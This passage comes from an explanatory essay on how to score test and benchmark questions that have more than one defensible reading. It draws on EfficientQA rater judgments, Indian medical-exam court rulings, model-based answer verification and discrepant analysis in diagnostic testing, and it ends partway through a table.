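Any-match scoring also lets a respondent use one reading for one item and a different reading for the next. Suppose a test asks whether the first Harry Potter film came out before 10 November 2001, and then whether it came out after that date. Someone who answers yes to both gets two points, even though no single reading makes both answers right. The first answer is right only if "came out" refers to the premiere, and the second only if it refers to the general release.

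The philosopher David Lewis analysed the same pattern in logic in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). An ambiguous sentence and its negation can each be true on some disambiguation, but they can't both be true if the ambiguous word keeps one meaning throughout. Lewis also recalls that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice that these beliefs conflicted because he relied on different ones in different situations.

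For items that share an ambiguity, the grader can require one reading for the whole group. If A_i(r) is the set of right answers to item i under reading r, the two totals are

any-match total = Σ_i max_r 1[y_i ∈ A_i(r)]

consistent total = max_r Σ_i 1[y_i ∈ A_i(r)]

The first uses the most favourable reading of each item, while the second uses one reading for all of them. For the two film questions, the first gives a total of 2 and the second gives 1.

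Switching can be unintentional. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on number sequences with more than one valid continuation, such as 1, 2, 4, which can continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding one more each time). Average consistency across contexts ranged from 67% to 82%, and more capable models were more consistent.

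Most tests consist of unrelated items, so switching between senses of a word from one item to the next is harmless. Nobody has to use "bank" in the same sense in a question about rivers and a question about loans. Lewis points out that people even change senses within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", where most readers would take the first "bank" to mean a riverside and the second to mean a financial institution.

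### Noticing that there is a choice

Someone who gives one right answer may not know that there was another. Tang and colleagues give the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*. A model with information about two films of that name can find an answer for each, while a model with information about only the 2016 film can find only the answer "Scarlett Johansson". If both give that answer, any-match scoring gives them the same score, although only the first could have warned the user that the question was ambiguous.

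Su and Cardie found that models seldom mention the ambiguities they can recognise. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4o said yes for 80.3% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but when its task was simply to answer them, it asked a clarifying question only 0.5% of the time. The ten older models they tested did so between 0.2% and 4.9% of the time. GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous, so the 80.3% figure overstates how well it recognised ambiguity.

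Newer models also tend to answer before asking what the user meant. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had models talk to a simulated user who had one reading in mind and corrected any wrong assumption. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced this to 0.28, but it then asked 1.83 questions per conversation that the user had already heard or answered. Conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%.

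Asking is also unnecessary when every reading leads to the same answer. If two people disagree about whether price or location matters more, but one apartment is best either way, an assistant can recommend it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built 4,320 tasks on this principle. A model should complete half of them without asking a question or proposing a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision on 321 tasks, and on 303 of these it should have completed the task. The prompts were partly responsible. On a separate set of paired tasks, the share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 76.7% to 98.3% when Li and colleagues spelled out what a response had to contain.

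Any-match scoring doesn't measure the skills of noticing an ambiguity and deciding whether to raise it. Evaluations should test these separately, by instructing respondents to point out ambiguities. Deducting points from a correct answer because the respondent didn't ask for clarification would also penalise someone who saw the other reading and sensibly judged it too unlikely to mention.

### Some reading, every reading or the stated one

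Any-match scoring accepts a response that is correct under at least one reading of the question. A stricter rule would require the response to be correct under every reading, so that the questioner gets a correct answer whatever they meant. A third rule would require the respondent to state which reading they are using, and the answer would be scored under that reading.

Philosophers face a similar choice about ambiguous sentences. Lewis holds that an ambiguous sentence is strictly speaking neither true nor false, since only its disambiguations are true or false. The closest it can come to being true is to be true on some disambiguation. Under supervaluationism, a theory mainly of vague language, a sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. The two standards differ only over sentences that are true on some disambiguations and false on others.

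The table applies the three scoring rules to the film question. It assumes that the grader checks only the dates under the first two rules and accepts a month as precise enough.

| Response | Some reading | Every reading | Stated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 November 2001" | 1 | 0 | None stated |
| "It opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "It opened in cinemas on 4 November 2001" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
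| "November 2001" | 1 | 1 | None stated |
| "It premiered on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a response must be right on every reading, the vague answer "November 2001" passes here, while an exact date that is correct on one reading oddly fails. The rule works better for decisions, such as the apartment example, because one action can be right whichever preference turns out to matter.

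The stated-reading rule is the only one of the three that gives the true claim about the cinema opening a higher mark than the false one. It also catches answers that leave out a necessary condition. *ConditionalQA* (2021), a dataset of questions whose answers may hold only in certain circumstances, includes a question about whether a very small company can still file simplified accounts. The right answer is yes, provided that its balance sheet is under a limit. The best model of the time answered yes without the condition, which would have earned the point if the scoring had matched only the answer. In 14.4% of that model's errors, the answer was right but the conditions were wrong.

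For this rule to work, respondents have to state their readings, and the statements have to match what they did. In Xu and colleagues' study, when models stated an interpretation, it matched their database query 99–100% of the time. But they said that the request left a choice open in only 38–70% of cases, even though the prompt told them to mention important assumptions. The grader also has to check the stated reading, not just the answer. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to write each answer next to its interpretation, but their training reward compared only the answers with the key. They relied on human judges to confirm that the interpretations explained the answers.

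Lewis also argues that logic doesn't require fully disambiguated sentences, as long as each sentence in an argument is true on all its remaining disambiguations or false on all of them. This suggests that a test designer needs to resolve only the ambiguities that change whether a response is right.

### Putting bounds on accuracy

If a questioner meant one of the defensible readings, a response that is right on every reading is right on the one they meant, and a response that is right on the one they meant is right on some reading. Over a whole test, therefore,

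share right on every reading ≤ share right on the intended readings ≤ share right on some reading

Suppose a test has 80 clear items and 20 ambiguous ones. A respondent gets 72 of the clear items right and, on 18 of the ambiguous ones, gives an answer that is right on one reading but not on the others. The respondent scores 72% if answers must be right on every reading, and 90% if they need to be right on only one. Accuracy on the readings the questioners had in mind is somewhere from 72% to 90%, and the marks alone can't narrow that range.

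The interval between the score for getting at least one reading right and the score for getting every reading right can be very wide. Su and Cardie report results for 575 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, with an average of 4.3 rewritten versions each. GPT-4.1 got at least one reading right for 63.5% of the questions and every reading right for 21.4%. It answered 55.0% of the individual rewritten questions correctly. Getting every reading right is a demanding standard, since it usually meant knowing several different facts.

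To compute either end of this interval, the designer must know every item's readings. Guerdan and colleagues point out that finding them can be too expensive, and is feasible only for tests whose items don't change. They propose two ways to estimate the any-match score from the single-key score and partial knowledge of which items are ambiguous. If every key is right on at least one reading, the single-key score is the lower limit, and the designer has to estimate only the upper limit.

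The prevalence bound uses only an estimate of how many items are ambiguous, which the designer can get by checking a random sample. If M is the single-key score and q is the share of ambiguous items, then

M ≤ any-match score ≤ M + min(q, 1 − M)

because only a response that missed the key on an ambiguous item can gain a point. Suppose the respondent above matched the key on 9 of the 18 ambiguous items they answered acceptably. Their single-key score is 72 + 9 = 81%. With 20% of items ambiguous, all 19 misses could have been on ambiguous items, so the any-match score could be anywhere from 81% to 100%.

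The partition bound also uses information about which items are ambiguous. The designer sorts the items into a clear group and a possibly ambiguous group, and only misses in the second group can be rescored as correct. The respondent missed the key on 11 of the 20 ambiguous items, so the interval shrinks to 81–92%. The true any-match score, 90%, lies inside both intervals. The partition bound was also much narrower than the prevalence bound in Guerdan and colleagues' synthetic experiment. Their framework covers only tasks in which the respondent chooses from fixed options, so it doesn't apply directly to open questions such as the one about the film's release date.

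To sort the items with little effort, Guerdan and colleagues suggest measuring how often human raters or models agree, and treating items with low agreement as possibly ambiguous. This can fail when everyone overlooks the same reading. Wang and colleagues' annotators were unanimous on 93% of the financial questions, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer, although every question had one. Sorting by agreement would put nearly all of those questions in the clear group, making the upper bound too low. A designer who uses this method should have someone search a random sample of the clear group for missed readings, and raise the upper bound if they find any.

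## Who decides which readings are defensible

Any-match scoring needs a list of defensible readings, and someone has to approve it. That could be the item's author, hired raters, a panel of outside experts, or a model that checks answers against evidence.

| | What they know | Interest in the result | Do they see responses before ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | What the question was supposed to mean | Avoiding an embarrassing mistake, or ending complaints | Not when writing the key, but usually once somebody challenges it |
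| Hired raters | Everyday usage, and whatever a quick search turns up | Usually little, either in who wins or in spending long on one item | Yes, if their job is to mark responses |
| Outside experts | The subject, though not always how other people read the question | Usually little, unless they have ties to the testing body or the respondents | Depends on what the organiser sends them |
| Verifying model | Its training data and the evidence in its prompt | None that is obvious, but the people who run it may want a particular result | Yes |

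### Asking the author

In many benchmarks, nobody can ask the person who wrote a question what they meant. The annotators of Natural Questions, for example, had only a stranger's Google search and a Wikipedia page. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a match in which trivia players competed against computers on questions of this kind, including "who said i'll make mincemeat out of you". The players reasonably took this to mean who coined the phrase, but the answer key listed Klondike Kat, the cartoon character best known for saying it.

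Exam authors can explain what they meant, but they may be wrong about the answer, and their employer may not want to admit it. *Kanpur University And Others v. Samir Gupta And Others* (Chandrachud, 1983) concerned applicants to Indian medical colleges whose correct answers didn't match the paper-setter's faulty key. The university argued that a key should be open to challenge only if it was wrong on its face. India's Supreme Court ruled for the students but set a strict standard for later challenges. According to the summary on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, a key stands unless "no reasonable body of men well-versed" in the subject would regard it as correct.

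The Court used this test to decide whether the existing key could stand, and a single key can pass it even if a second answer is equally good. It would be a generous test for adding answers, because it would admit any answer that some reasonable group of experts would accept, which is close to the definition of a defensible reading. In a follow-up case, also on Indian Kanoon, the Court looked to acknowledged textbooks as evidence that a student's answer was right.

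### Three raters and a vote

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition for question-answering systems, most of which had to meet strict memory limits. Its questions were Google searches, and each answer key contained answers from up to five annotators. The organisers knew that such keys miss correct answers, so they also had three human raters judge each answer from the leading systems.

A rater first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary. The rater next decided whether the question was ambiguous, for example because the answer depends on when or where someone asks it. The rater then marked each answer "definitely correct" (right under a usual interpretation), "possibly correct" (right under some interpretation) or "definitely incorrect". An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters marked it so, and as possibly correct if at least two marked it either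 "definitely correct" or "possibly correct".

| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| UCLNLP-FB (University College London and Facebook) | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

Human marking put Facebook's Hybrid ahead of Microsoft's system. In the contest for systems under 500 MiB, it moved NAVER's system from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 ahead, and the lenient standard widened that lead to 7.6. Microsoft's system gained 11.8 points when human marking replaced exact match and another 12.3 when the human standard went from strict to lenient, so how unusual a reading the markers could accept mattered as much as whether people did the marking.

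Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct and 76.7% of the time on whether it was at least possibly correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether the question was ambiguous. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.226 for the ambiguity judgments. Given the 61.3% agreement, this implies that raters would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. AmbigQA's annotators also often accepted readings they had not thought of themselves.

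### Who has the most Super Bowl rings

One of the searches was "who has the most superbowl rings". Players and coaches on the team that wins the Super Bowl, the championship of American football, receive rings. The organisers list three readings: the person with the most rings (counting coaches), the player with the most, and the team with the most. All three raters called the question ambiguous, but they disagreed about which readings were valid.

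"Tom Brady" is right if the question is about players. Two raters marked it definitely correct and none marked it incorrect, so it earned the point under both the strict and lenient standards. "Pittsburgh Steelers" is right if the question is about teams. One rater marked it definitely correct, one possibly correct and one incorrect. It failed the strict standard because only one rater was sure of it, but passed the lenient one because two of the three considered it at least possibly correct. If the rater who marked it possibly correct had marked it incorrect, it would have failed both.

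Two coaches have more rings than Brady, so his name is wrong on the most literal reading of "who". The raters apparently guessed that the person searching had players in mind. That is probably a good guess about what people usually want, but a complete acceptable-answer set should also contain the coach with the most rings. Marking responses can't produce a complete set, because raters judge only the answers that systems give. If no system names a coach, the raters never have to decide whether a coach is acceptable.

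The organisers also scored the systems on only the clear questions, the 51.5% for which no rater reported ambiguity and at least three of the five original annotators had found a short answer. The gap between the strict and lenient scores shrank from 12.3 points to 2.9 for Microsoft's system and from 12.5 to 2.9 for Facebook's Hybrid. Some of this follows from how they chose the questions, since a rater who sees only one reading has little reason to mark an answer "possibly correct". In the figures from Min and colleagues, the leader stayed the same but Microsoft's system dropped from second to third, behind a smaller one from Facebook, although they say that the overall rankings did not change.

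The lenient standard also let in some bad answers. For each standard, the organisers examined 50 questions on which the raters had accepted an answer that was missing from the key. In the "definitely correct" sample, they considered all the accepted answers as valid as the key's. In the "possibly correct" sample, up to 18% of the questions had an answer that they considered closer to invalid. One system answered "great depression" when asked what else the United States was facing while it dealt with the depression. At least two raters must have accepted another system's date of "some 185 billion years ago" for a type of rock. That is more than ten times the age of the universe, and the answer was probably missing a decimal point.

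### Two answers in a medical entrance exam

In India in 2024, a decision to accept a second answer affected who got into medical school. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India and Others* (2024), 2,333,297 people took the NEET-UG entrance exam that May, competing for about 108,000 places. The exam had 180 questions. A correct answer earned four marks, and a wrong answer lost one.

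A physics question asked which of two statements were correct. The first was that atoms are electrically neutral because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative charges. The second was that "atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum". The National Testing Agency's answer key gave option 4, that only the first was correct. Candidates complained that an older edition of a standard school textbook supported option 2, that both were correct, and the agency decided to accept either answer.

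Both options treat the first statement as correct. Once both were accepted, anyone who knew that got four marks whatever they thought of the second statement, so the question no longer tested the second statement. Accepting both also raised the expected score of a random guess from 0.25 marks (0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1) to 1.5 (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1).

Other candidates objected in court. On 22 July the judges asked the director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi to appoint three experts, and by the next day three physicists had chosen option 4. Chandrachud (2024), in *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, accepted their opinion and held that the agency's decision to reward both answers was not justified. (The 1983 judgment was by his father, also chief justice.)

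NDTV (2024) reported that the number of candidates with full marks fell from 67 to 17. Six of the 67 had already lost their place because of a separate dispute about lost exam time. That left 61, the figure Rediff (2024) gives for the results just before the physics ruling. Thakur, in *The Tribune*, attributes the other 44 to the physics question. Those 44 lost the four marks and took the one-mark penalty, so they ended on 715 out of 720, behind the 17 with full marks and six people with 716. Rediff's *Over 4 lakh students to lose 5 marks in NEET-UG* (2024) puts the number who lost five marks at over 400,000, more than one in six of those who took the exam.

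Nearly everyone who argued about the key had something to gain. Careers360 reported that a lawyer for one candidate with full marks asked the judges to accept both answers because her client's rank would otherwise fall. According to NDTV, the agency told the Court that both were "possible answers", but also said it expected students to use the new textbook. An examiner under pressure has a reason to accept more answers, because doing so gives the people who complained their marks and makes everybody else's rank slightly worse.

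Outside experts can also have ties to one side. In the same case, the petitioners objected to a statistical analysis by IIT Madras because the institute's director sat on the testing agency's general body. The Court rejected the objection, partly because the seat came automatically with the director's job.

### What the Court asked its experts

Chandrachud points out that options 2 and 4 are mutually exclusive, but mutually exclusive answers can each be right under a different reading, as the two release dates of the Harry Potter film are. His better reason is that the complaint rested on an outdated textbook. A false sentence in a textbook explains a student's mistake but doesn't give the question a second meaning. The superseded treatment guideline in Epstein's medical benchmark was a similar case.

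A better argument for option 2 would have been that "stable" is ambiguous. Some elements exist only in radioactive forms, so the second statement is false if "stable" means that the nucleus doesn't decay. But physicists also call an atom stable because its electrons don't spiral into the nucleus, and in that sense the statement is arguably true. Whether a well-prepared student could reasonably read it that way depends on how the syllabus uses the word.

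The judges asked the three physicists which option was correct. Experts asked that question usually name one option, even if they can see a case for another. To find out whether an item has several defensible readings, the organiser has to ask, for each option, whether a reasonable interpretation makes it right and what that interpretation is.

Deleting the question was another possibility. The petitioners cited the 1983 ruling for the principle that examiners should delete questions that appear ambiguous. Under the exam's rules, everyone would then have received four marks. This would have treated the two groups equally, but cancelled the advantage of candidates who knew the second statement was false. The Court found nothing wrong with the question and kept it.

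### Letting models check the evidence

Expert panels are impractical for a collection of 50,000 questions. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, collected alternative answers automatically so that they could train a model to give several answers where a question allows them. Their method has four steps:

1. Five models that can search Wikipedia each try the question 16 times, which gives 80 attempts.
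2. A program removes answers that mean the same as the key. If none of a model's 16 attempts matched the key, the program discards all that model's answers, on the assumption that it can't solve the question.
3. Four other models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, read the question, the record of the search and the proposed answer. The answer survives if at least three of them judge that the evidence fully supports it.
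4. One of those four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, merges surviving answers that mean the same, such as "five" and "5".

This produced alternatives for 19.0% of 49,938 questions. Two of the researchers checked samples of 100 surviving answers for each possible voting threshold. The last column of the table is the number of answers kept multiplied by the share they judged valid.

| Votes needed | Answers kept | Judged valid by people | Estimated valid answers kept |
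|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

Requiring three votes instead of one removes nearly all the errors but also about half of the valid answers. The share of answers accepted also depends on the verifier. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 20.8% of the proposed answers fully supported, compared with 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

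In the second step, the program discarded every answer to 13.2% of the questions because none of the 80 attempts matched the key, and voting can't fix this. Many of these questions were presumably just hard. Others may have a faulty key or one based on an unusual reading, and those questions most need another answer. The method also always keeps the original answer, even if it is wrong.

Verifiers can only be as reliable as their evidence. At EfficientQA, a system named Fort Hood as the largest American military base by population. The right answer was Fort Bragg, but Wikipedia's page on Fort Hood listed it as the most populous, and the human trivia team made the same mistake. If a verifier's only evidence is a search record containing that page, accepting Fort Hood is reasonable. In A²Search, the record also includes the reasoning of the model that proposed the answer, so it contains an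 argument for the answer and possibly none against it.

An alternative answer can also be supported by evidence without reflecting a different reading of the question. One question asks how the music of Ceephax Acid Crew and Squarepusher is similar. The key lists drum and bass, and the trained model's alternative was acid house. If both are true, they are two parts of one answer. Another question asks who praised Islamic philosophy's most influential figure as "one of the greatest thinkers". The key lists George Sarton, who said this of Avicenna. The model added Oliver Leaman, who described Mulla Sadra as the most important thinker, which is a different claim.

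A reading reaches the verifiers only if at least one of the five search models tries it. The method found alternatives for 19.3% of its questions from Natural Questions, while AmbigQA's annotators listed several answers for 47% of their training questions, which also come from Natural Questions. AmbigQA counts some questions as ambiguous only because the answer changes from year to year, so the method probably misses less than this comparison suggests.

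Even so, the wider keys were useful for training. A model trained on them averaged 48.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 44.4 for one trained on the same questions with single answers. The benchmarks kept their own keys, so the gain didn't come from accepting the new alternatives. A few wrong answers among thousands may hardly affect what a model learns, but in a test each one gives false credit to every system that makes that mistake.

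### Naming the reading

One rule these cases suggest is to add an answer to the set only if there is evidence for both the answer and the reading it depends on. As in AmbigQA, whoever proposes an answer would have to write a version of the question that a competent person could take the original to mean, then show that the answer is right for that version. The table applies this rule to the disputed answers in this section.

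| Proposed answer | Version of the question | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom Brady" | Which player has the most Super Bowl rings? | Accept |
| "Pittsburgh Steelers" | Which team has the most Super Bowl rings? | Accept if people use "who" for teams |
| Option 2 in the physics question | Is it true that the electrons of every element's atoms stay out of the nucleus? | Ask experts whether the syllabus allows this sense of "stable" |
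| "Fort Hood" | None | Reject, despite the Wikipedia page |
| "Some 185 billion years ago" | None | Reject |

The rule separates Fort Hood from the Steelers, although a verifier could find a supporting page for either. Applying it still takes judgement. People who follow sport may naturally mean a team when they ask "who" has won the most titles, while others may not. But the remaining disagreement is about one point of usage, which the designer can ask more people about.

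### When to fix the set, and what to hide

A designer could also fix the set before anybody sees the responses, so that nobody can argue for an answer because they gave it. The testing agency would then have had to decide about option 2 before any candidate had marks to lose. This works well for multiple-choice items, because a panel can rule on every option in advance. On open questions it would leave out many good answers, because people find it hard to think of other readings unprompted. It would also have prevented the agency from correcting the faulty key in the Kanpur case.

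A compromise is to fix a first version of the acceptable-answer set in advance and let a second group revise it after the responses arrive. The designer then rescores all the responses and reports the scores under both versions. The second group should check accepted answers as well as rejected ones, because reviewing only rejected answers can only raise scores.

Hiding who gave each answer takes little effort and prevents favouritism toward a company or a well-known model. The judges in Kamalloo and colleagues' study of question answering worked this way. Hiding the source would have achieved less in the medical exam, because everybody knew which option each side wanted. The organiser can also hide how many people gave an answer, since a popular answer may point to a natural reading but may equally come from a common mistake, as the old textbook shows. When a model verifies the answers,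 the organiser can similarly remove the proposing model's reasoning and show only the sources it found.

### Publishing the disagreements

The organiser can also publish how each judge voted, so that readers can recalculate the scores under a stricter or looser rule and see whether the ranking changes. Split votes can be common. In EfficientQA, pairs of raters disagreed 14.3% of the time about whether an answer was definitely correct. When three raters split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the raters must have split on about 21% of the answers (14.3 × 3/2). For the lenient standard, the figure is about 35%.

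Judges should give their reasons too. The rater who marked "Pittsburgh Steelers" incorrect may have thought that "who" can't refer to a team or that another team had more rings. Asking more people how they use "who" would help with the first objection, and anyone can check the second by looking up the winners.

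## How wide answer sets raise measured accuracy

As with the move from single-key to any-match scoring, adding an answer to an acceptable-answer set can never lower the score. If a designer widens the set for item i from A_i to B_i, every response that earned the point still does, and the score goes up by the share of responses that match only the added answers:

rise = (1/n) Σ 1[y_i ∈ B_i and y_i ∉ A_i]

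Widening an answer set raises measured accuracy whether the added answers are right or wrong. The systems at EfficientQA scored higher as the standard became more lenient, but their scores alone don't show how much of the increase came from correct answers.

### Recovered answers and false credit

Some of the responses that gain a point from a wider answer set were correct all along, and others are wrong but now get credit. A designer can estimate how much each group adds to measured accuracy by checking a random sample of the newly accepted responses, as Si and colleagues did for their aliases.

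Suppose a test has 10,000 items and a wider key raises a model's score from 60% to 68%, so 800 responses once marked wrong are now marked right. An auditor checks 40 of them and finds four that are wrong under every defensible reading. The auditor therefore estimates that 10% of the rise, or 0.8 points, is false credit and that the other 7.2 points come from acceptable answers the narrower key rejected. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the false share is wide, running from about 4% to 23%, or 0.3 to 1.8 points.

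The audit will miss answers that were right only by accident, such as a misremembered premiere date that happens to match the general release date. On a multiple-choice test, the chance level gives a rough idea of how many such answers to expect.

### More acceptable options make guessing easier

If an item has m options and k_i of them are acceptable, a random guess succeeds with probability k_i/m. The chance level for the whole test is the average:

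chance = (1/n) Σ k_i/m

On a test of 100 items with four options each, random guessing scores 25% on average if each item has one acceptable answer. If the designer accepts a second answer on 40 of the items, the average set grows to 1.4 answers and guessing scores (60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.5)/100 = 35%.

A standard correction assumes that a respondent knows a share s of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Accuracy is then s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives

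chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for someone who only guesses and 1 for someone who gets everything right.

| | Original key | Wider key |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers per item | 1 | 1.4 |
| Chance level | 25% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 68% |
| Chance-corrected score | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Accuracy rose by eight points, but the corrected score rose by only 0.04. If accuracy had risen to 65.3%, the corrected score would have been unchanged. On this model of guessing, a higher chance of guessing correctly would therefore account for 5.3 of the eight points, leaving 2.7 to be explained by something else.

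The correction can be unfair to people who don't guess. Someone who knows 60 answers and leaves the other 40 items blank scores 60% under both keys, but their corrected score falls from 0.47 to 0.38. The correction can also be too generous, because people don't guess at random. A wrong option that tempts many people is more likely to attract complaints, and so to end up in the key, than one that nobody chose.

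Correcting the whole test with one average chance level can also hide where a respondent did well. A score of 68% could consist of 42 of the 60 single-answer items and 26 of the 40 two-answer items. Corrected separately, those scores are 0.60 and 0.30, and their weighted average is 0.48, compared with 0.51 when the single average is used. Designers should therefore report items with different numbers of acceptable answers separately. They also have to leave out items on which every option is acceptable, because the chance level is 100% and the correction would divide by zero.

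### Larger sets are easier even when every answer is right

Open questions also become easier as the number of right answers grows, even though they have no list of options to guess from. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions divided equally among those with one, two, four and six correct answers.

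The questions follow fixed templates. One asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years. If the award has one winner a year, a longer period adds more correct answers without changing the form of the question. Another template lists up to three rivers and asks for a country that any of them flows through. To keep the answer lists complete, the researchers used only database records that showed signs of careful upkeep, then had experts look for errors and omissions.

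| Correct answers | Accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 59.9% |
| 6 | 61.7% |

Measured accuracy rose by 13.7 points, and more than half of that rise came from accepting a second answer. The extra answers are correct, so none of the rise came from errors in the key. Guessing may explain a little of the rise on questions that ask for a country, but hardly any on questions that ask for a prizewinner.

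The rise is much smaller than it would be if the model's ability to name each answer were independent of its ability to name the others. In that case, a model that could name any one answer 48% of the time could name at least one of two 73% of the time, and at least one of six 98% of the time. But a model that has little information about an award probably can't name any of its winners, so a longer period doesn't help much.

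A question about a longer period also requires less precise knowledge of dates. A model that misdates a 1996 win to 1994 would fail a question about who won in 1994 but pass one about who won from 1992 to 1997. The second answer is correct, but it takes less knowledge to give. Scores on two tests with different set sizes therefore aren't directly comparable, even if every entry in both answer keys is right.

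Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a poor guide to accuracy on questions with several correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, a confidence score based on this agreement fell from 51.3 to 35.9, because Llama alternated between different right answers. The score was therefore lowest on the easiest questions.

### Reviewing only the misses

Designers often find new acceptable answers by reviewing the responses that missed the key. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and matches the key on 600. Reviewers accept 60 of the 400 misses, which raises the score from 60% to 66%, but they don't check the 600 matches. If 30 of those are wrong, the model got 630 answers right, or 63%.

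More generally, if M is the share of responses that match the key, a the share of misses that are really right, and b the share of matches that are really wrong, then

score after reviewing misses = M + (1 − M) × a

score after reviewing both = M × (1 − b) + (1 − M) × a

The difference is M × b, so reviewing only the misses can overstate accuracy but never understate it, as long as the reviewers judge correctly. In the example, the review changed the score from three points too low to three points too high.

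A match can be wrong because the key is wrong, as with the outdated treatment rule in Epstein's medical benchmark. Checking every match would take a lot of work, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many are wrong. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 600 matches and finds five wrong, the estimate for all 600 is 30, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 67. That puts the corrected score between 59% and 65%.

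Unchecked matches matter more as models improve, because more of their responses match. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) studied apparent mistakes on ImageNet, a test in which models name what is in a photograph. On a version that accepts several labels for some images, a large model scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined all of them and found that in 44% of cases, the model's label was right or unclear, or the original label was faulty. One model had called a piece of unbaked dough a bagel, which is reasonable if the dough already has a bagel's shape. After the review, the score rose to 97.9%.

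The reviewers didn't check images where the models had matched the existing labels, which Vasudevan and colleagues list as a limitation. If 1% of this model's matches were wrong, reviewing them would lower its accuracy by almost one percentage point, more than half of its gain.

Reviewing whole questions is safer than reviewing individual responses. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. This method could catch a faulty key, and take away the undeserved points for matching it, only if at least one model didn't match it. Vendrow and colleagues say the number of errors they found is therefore only a lower bound, since all the models might, for example, read an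 ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote its key.

### The same bias in medical tests

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s. They often evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older one that also makes mistakes. In "discrepant analysis", they run a third test on the patients for whom the first two disagree, and use its result to decide which was right. The new test corresponds to the model, the older test to the answer key, and the third test to the reviewers.

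Discrepant analysis had a sensible purpose. A new test may detect infections that the old one misses, and a simple comparison would count those detections as errors, as Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. But in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) criticised how researchers were using the method to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. Lipman and Astles (1998) found in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that it usually makes a new test look better than it is. Some researchers replied that it had little effect on specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, but Hadgu disputed this.

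The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against the method in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which includes a worked example with 220 people.

| New test | Older test | People | Number who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
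| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Discrepant analysis rechecks only the nine disagreements. A perfect third test finds the new test right in eight of the nine, so the apparent agreement rises to 219 people, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people they agree on, and nobody has rechecked those results. The new test is right for 212 people, or 96.4%, so the original figure was half a point too low and the figure from discrepant analysis is about three points too high.

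Even a worthless third test would raise measured agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. FDA illustrates this with a coin flip. In this example, a coin would settle an average of 4.5 of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour, raising agreement to 98.0%. The remedy is to apply the best available method to at least some of the agreements as well.

Studies differ in how they handle disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 of them and reported that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also retested disagreements, but reported the results separately and left the main figures unchanged. Benchmark designers could likewise leave the main score unchanged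 and separately report the results of counting the answers their reviewers accept.

### Who gains most

A wider set helps some respondents more than others. Those who hedge can gain a lot, depending on how the grader treats a response with several answers. The table shows the chance that a respondent who knows nothing earns the point on a four-option item.

| | One acceptable option | Two acceptable options |
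|---|---|---|
| Names one option | 25% | 50% |
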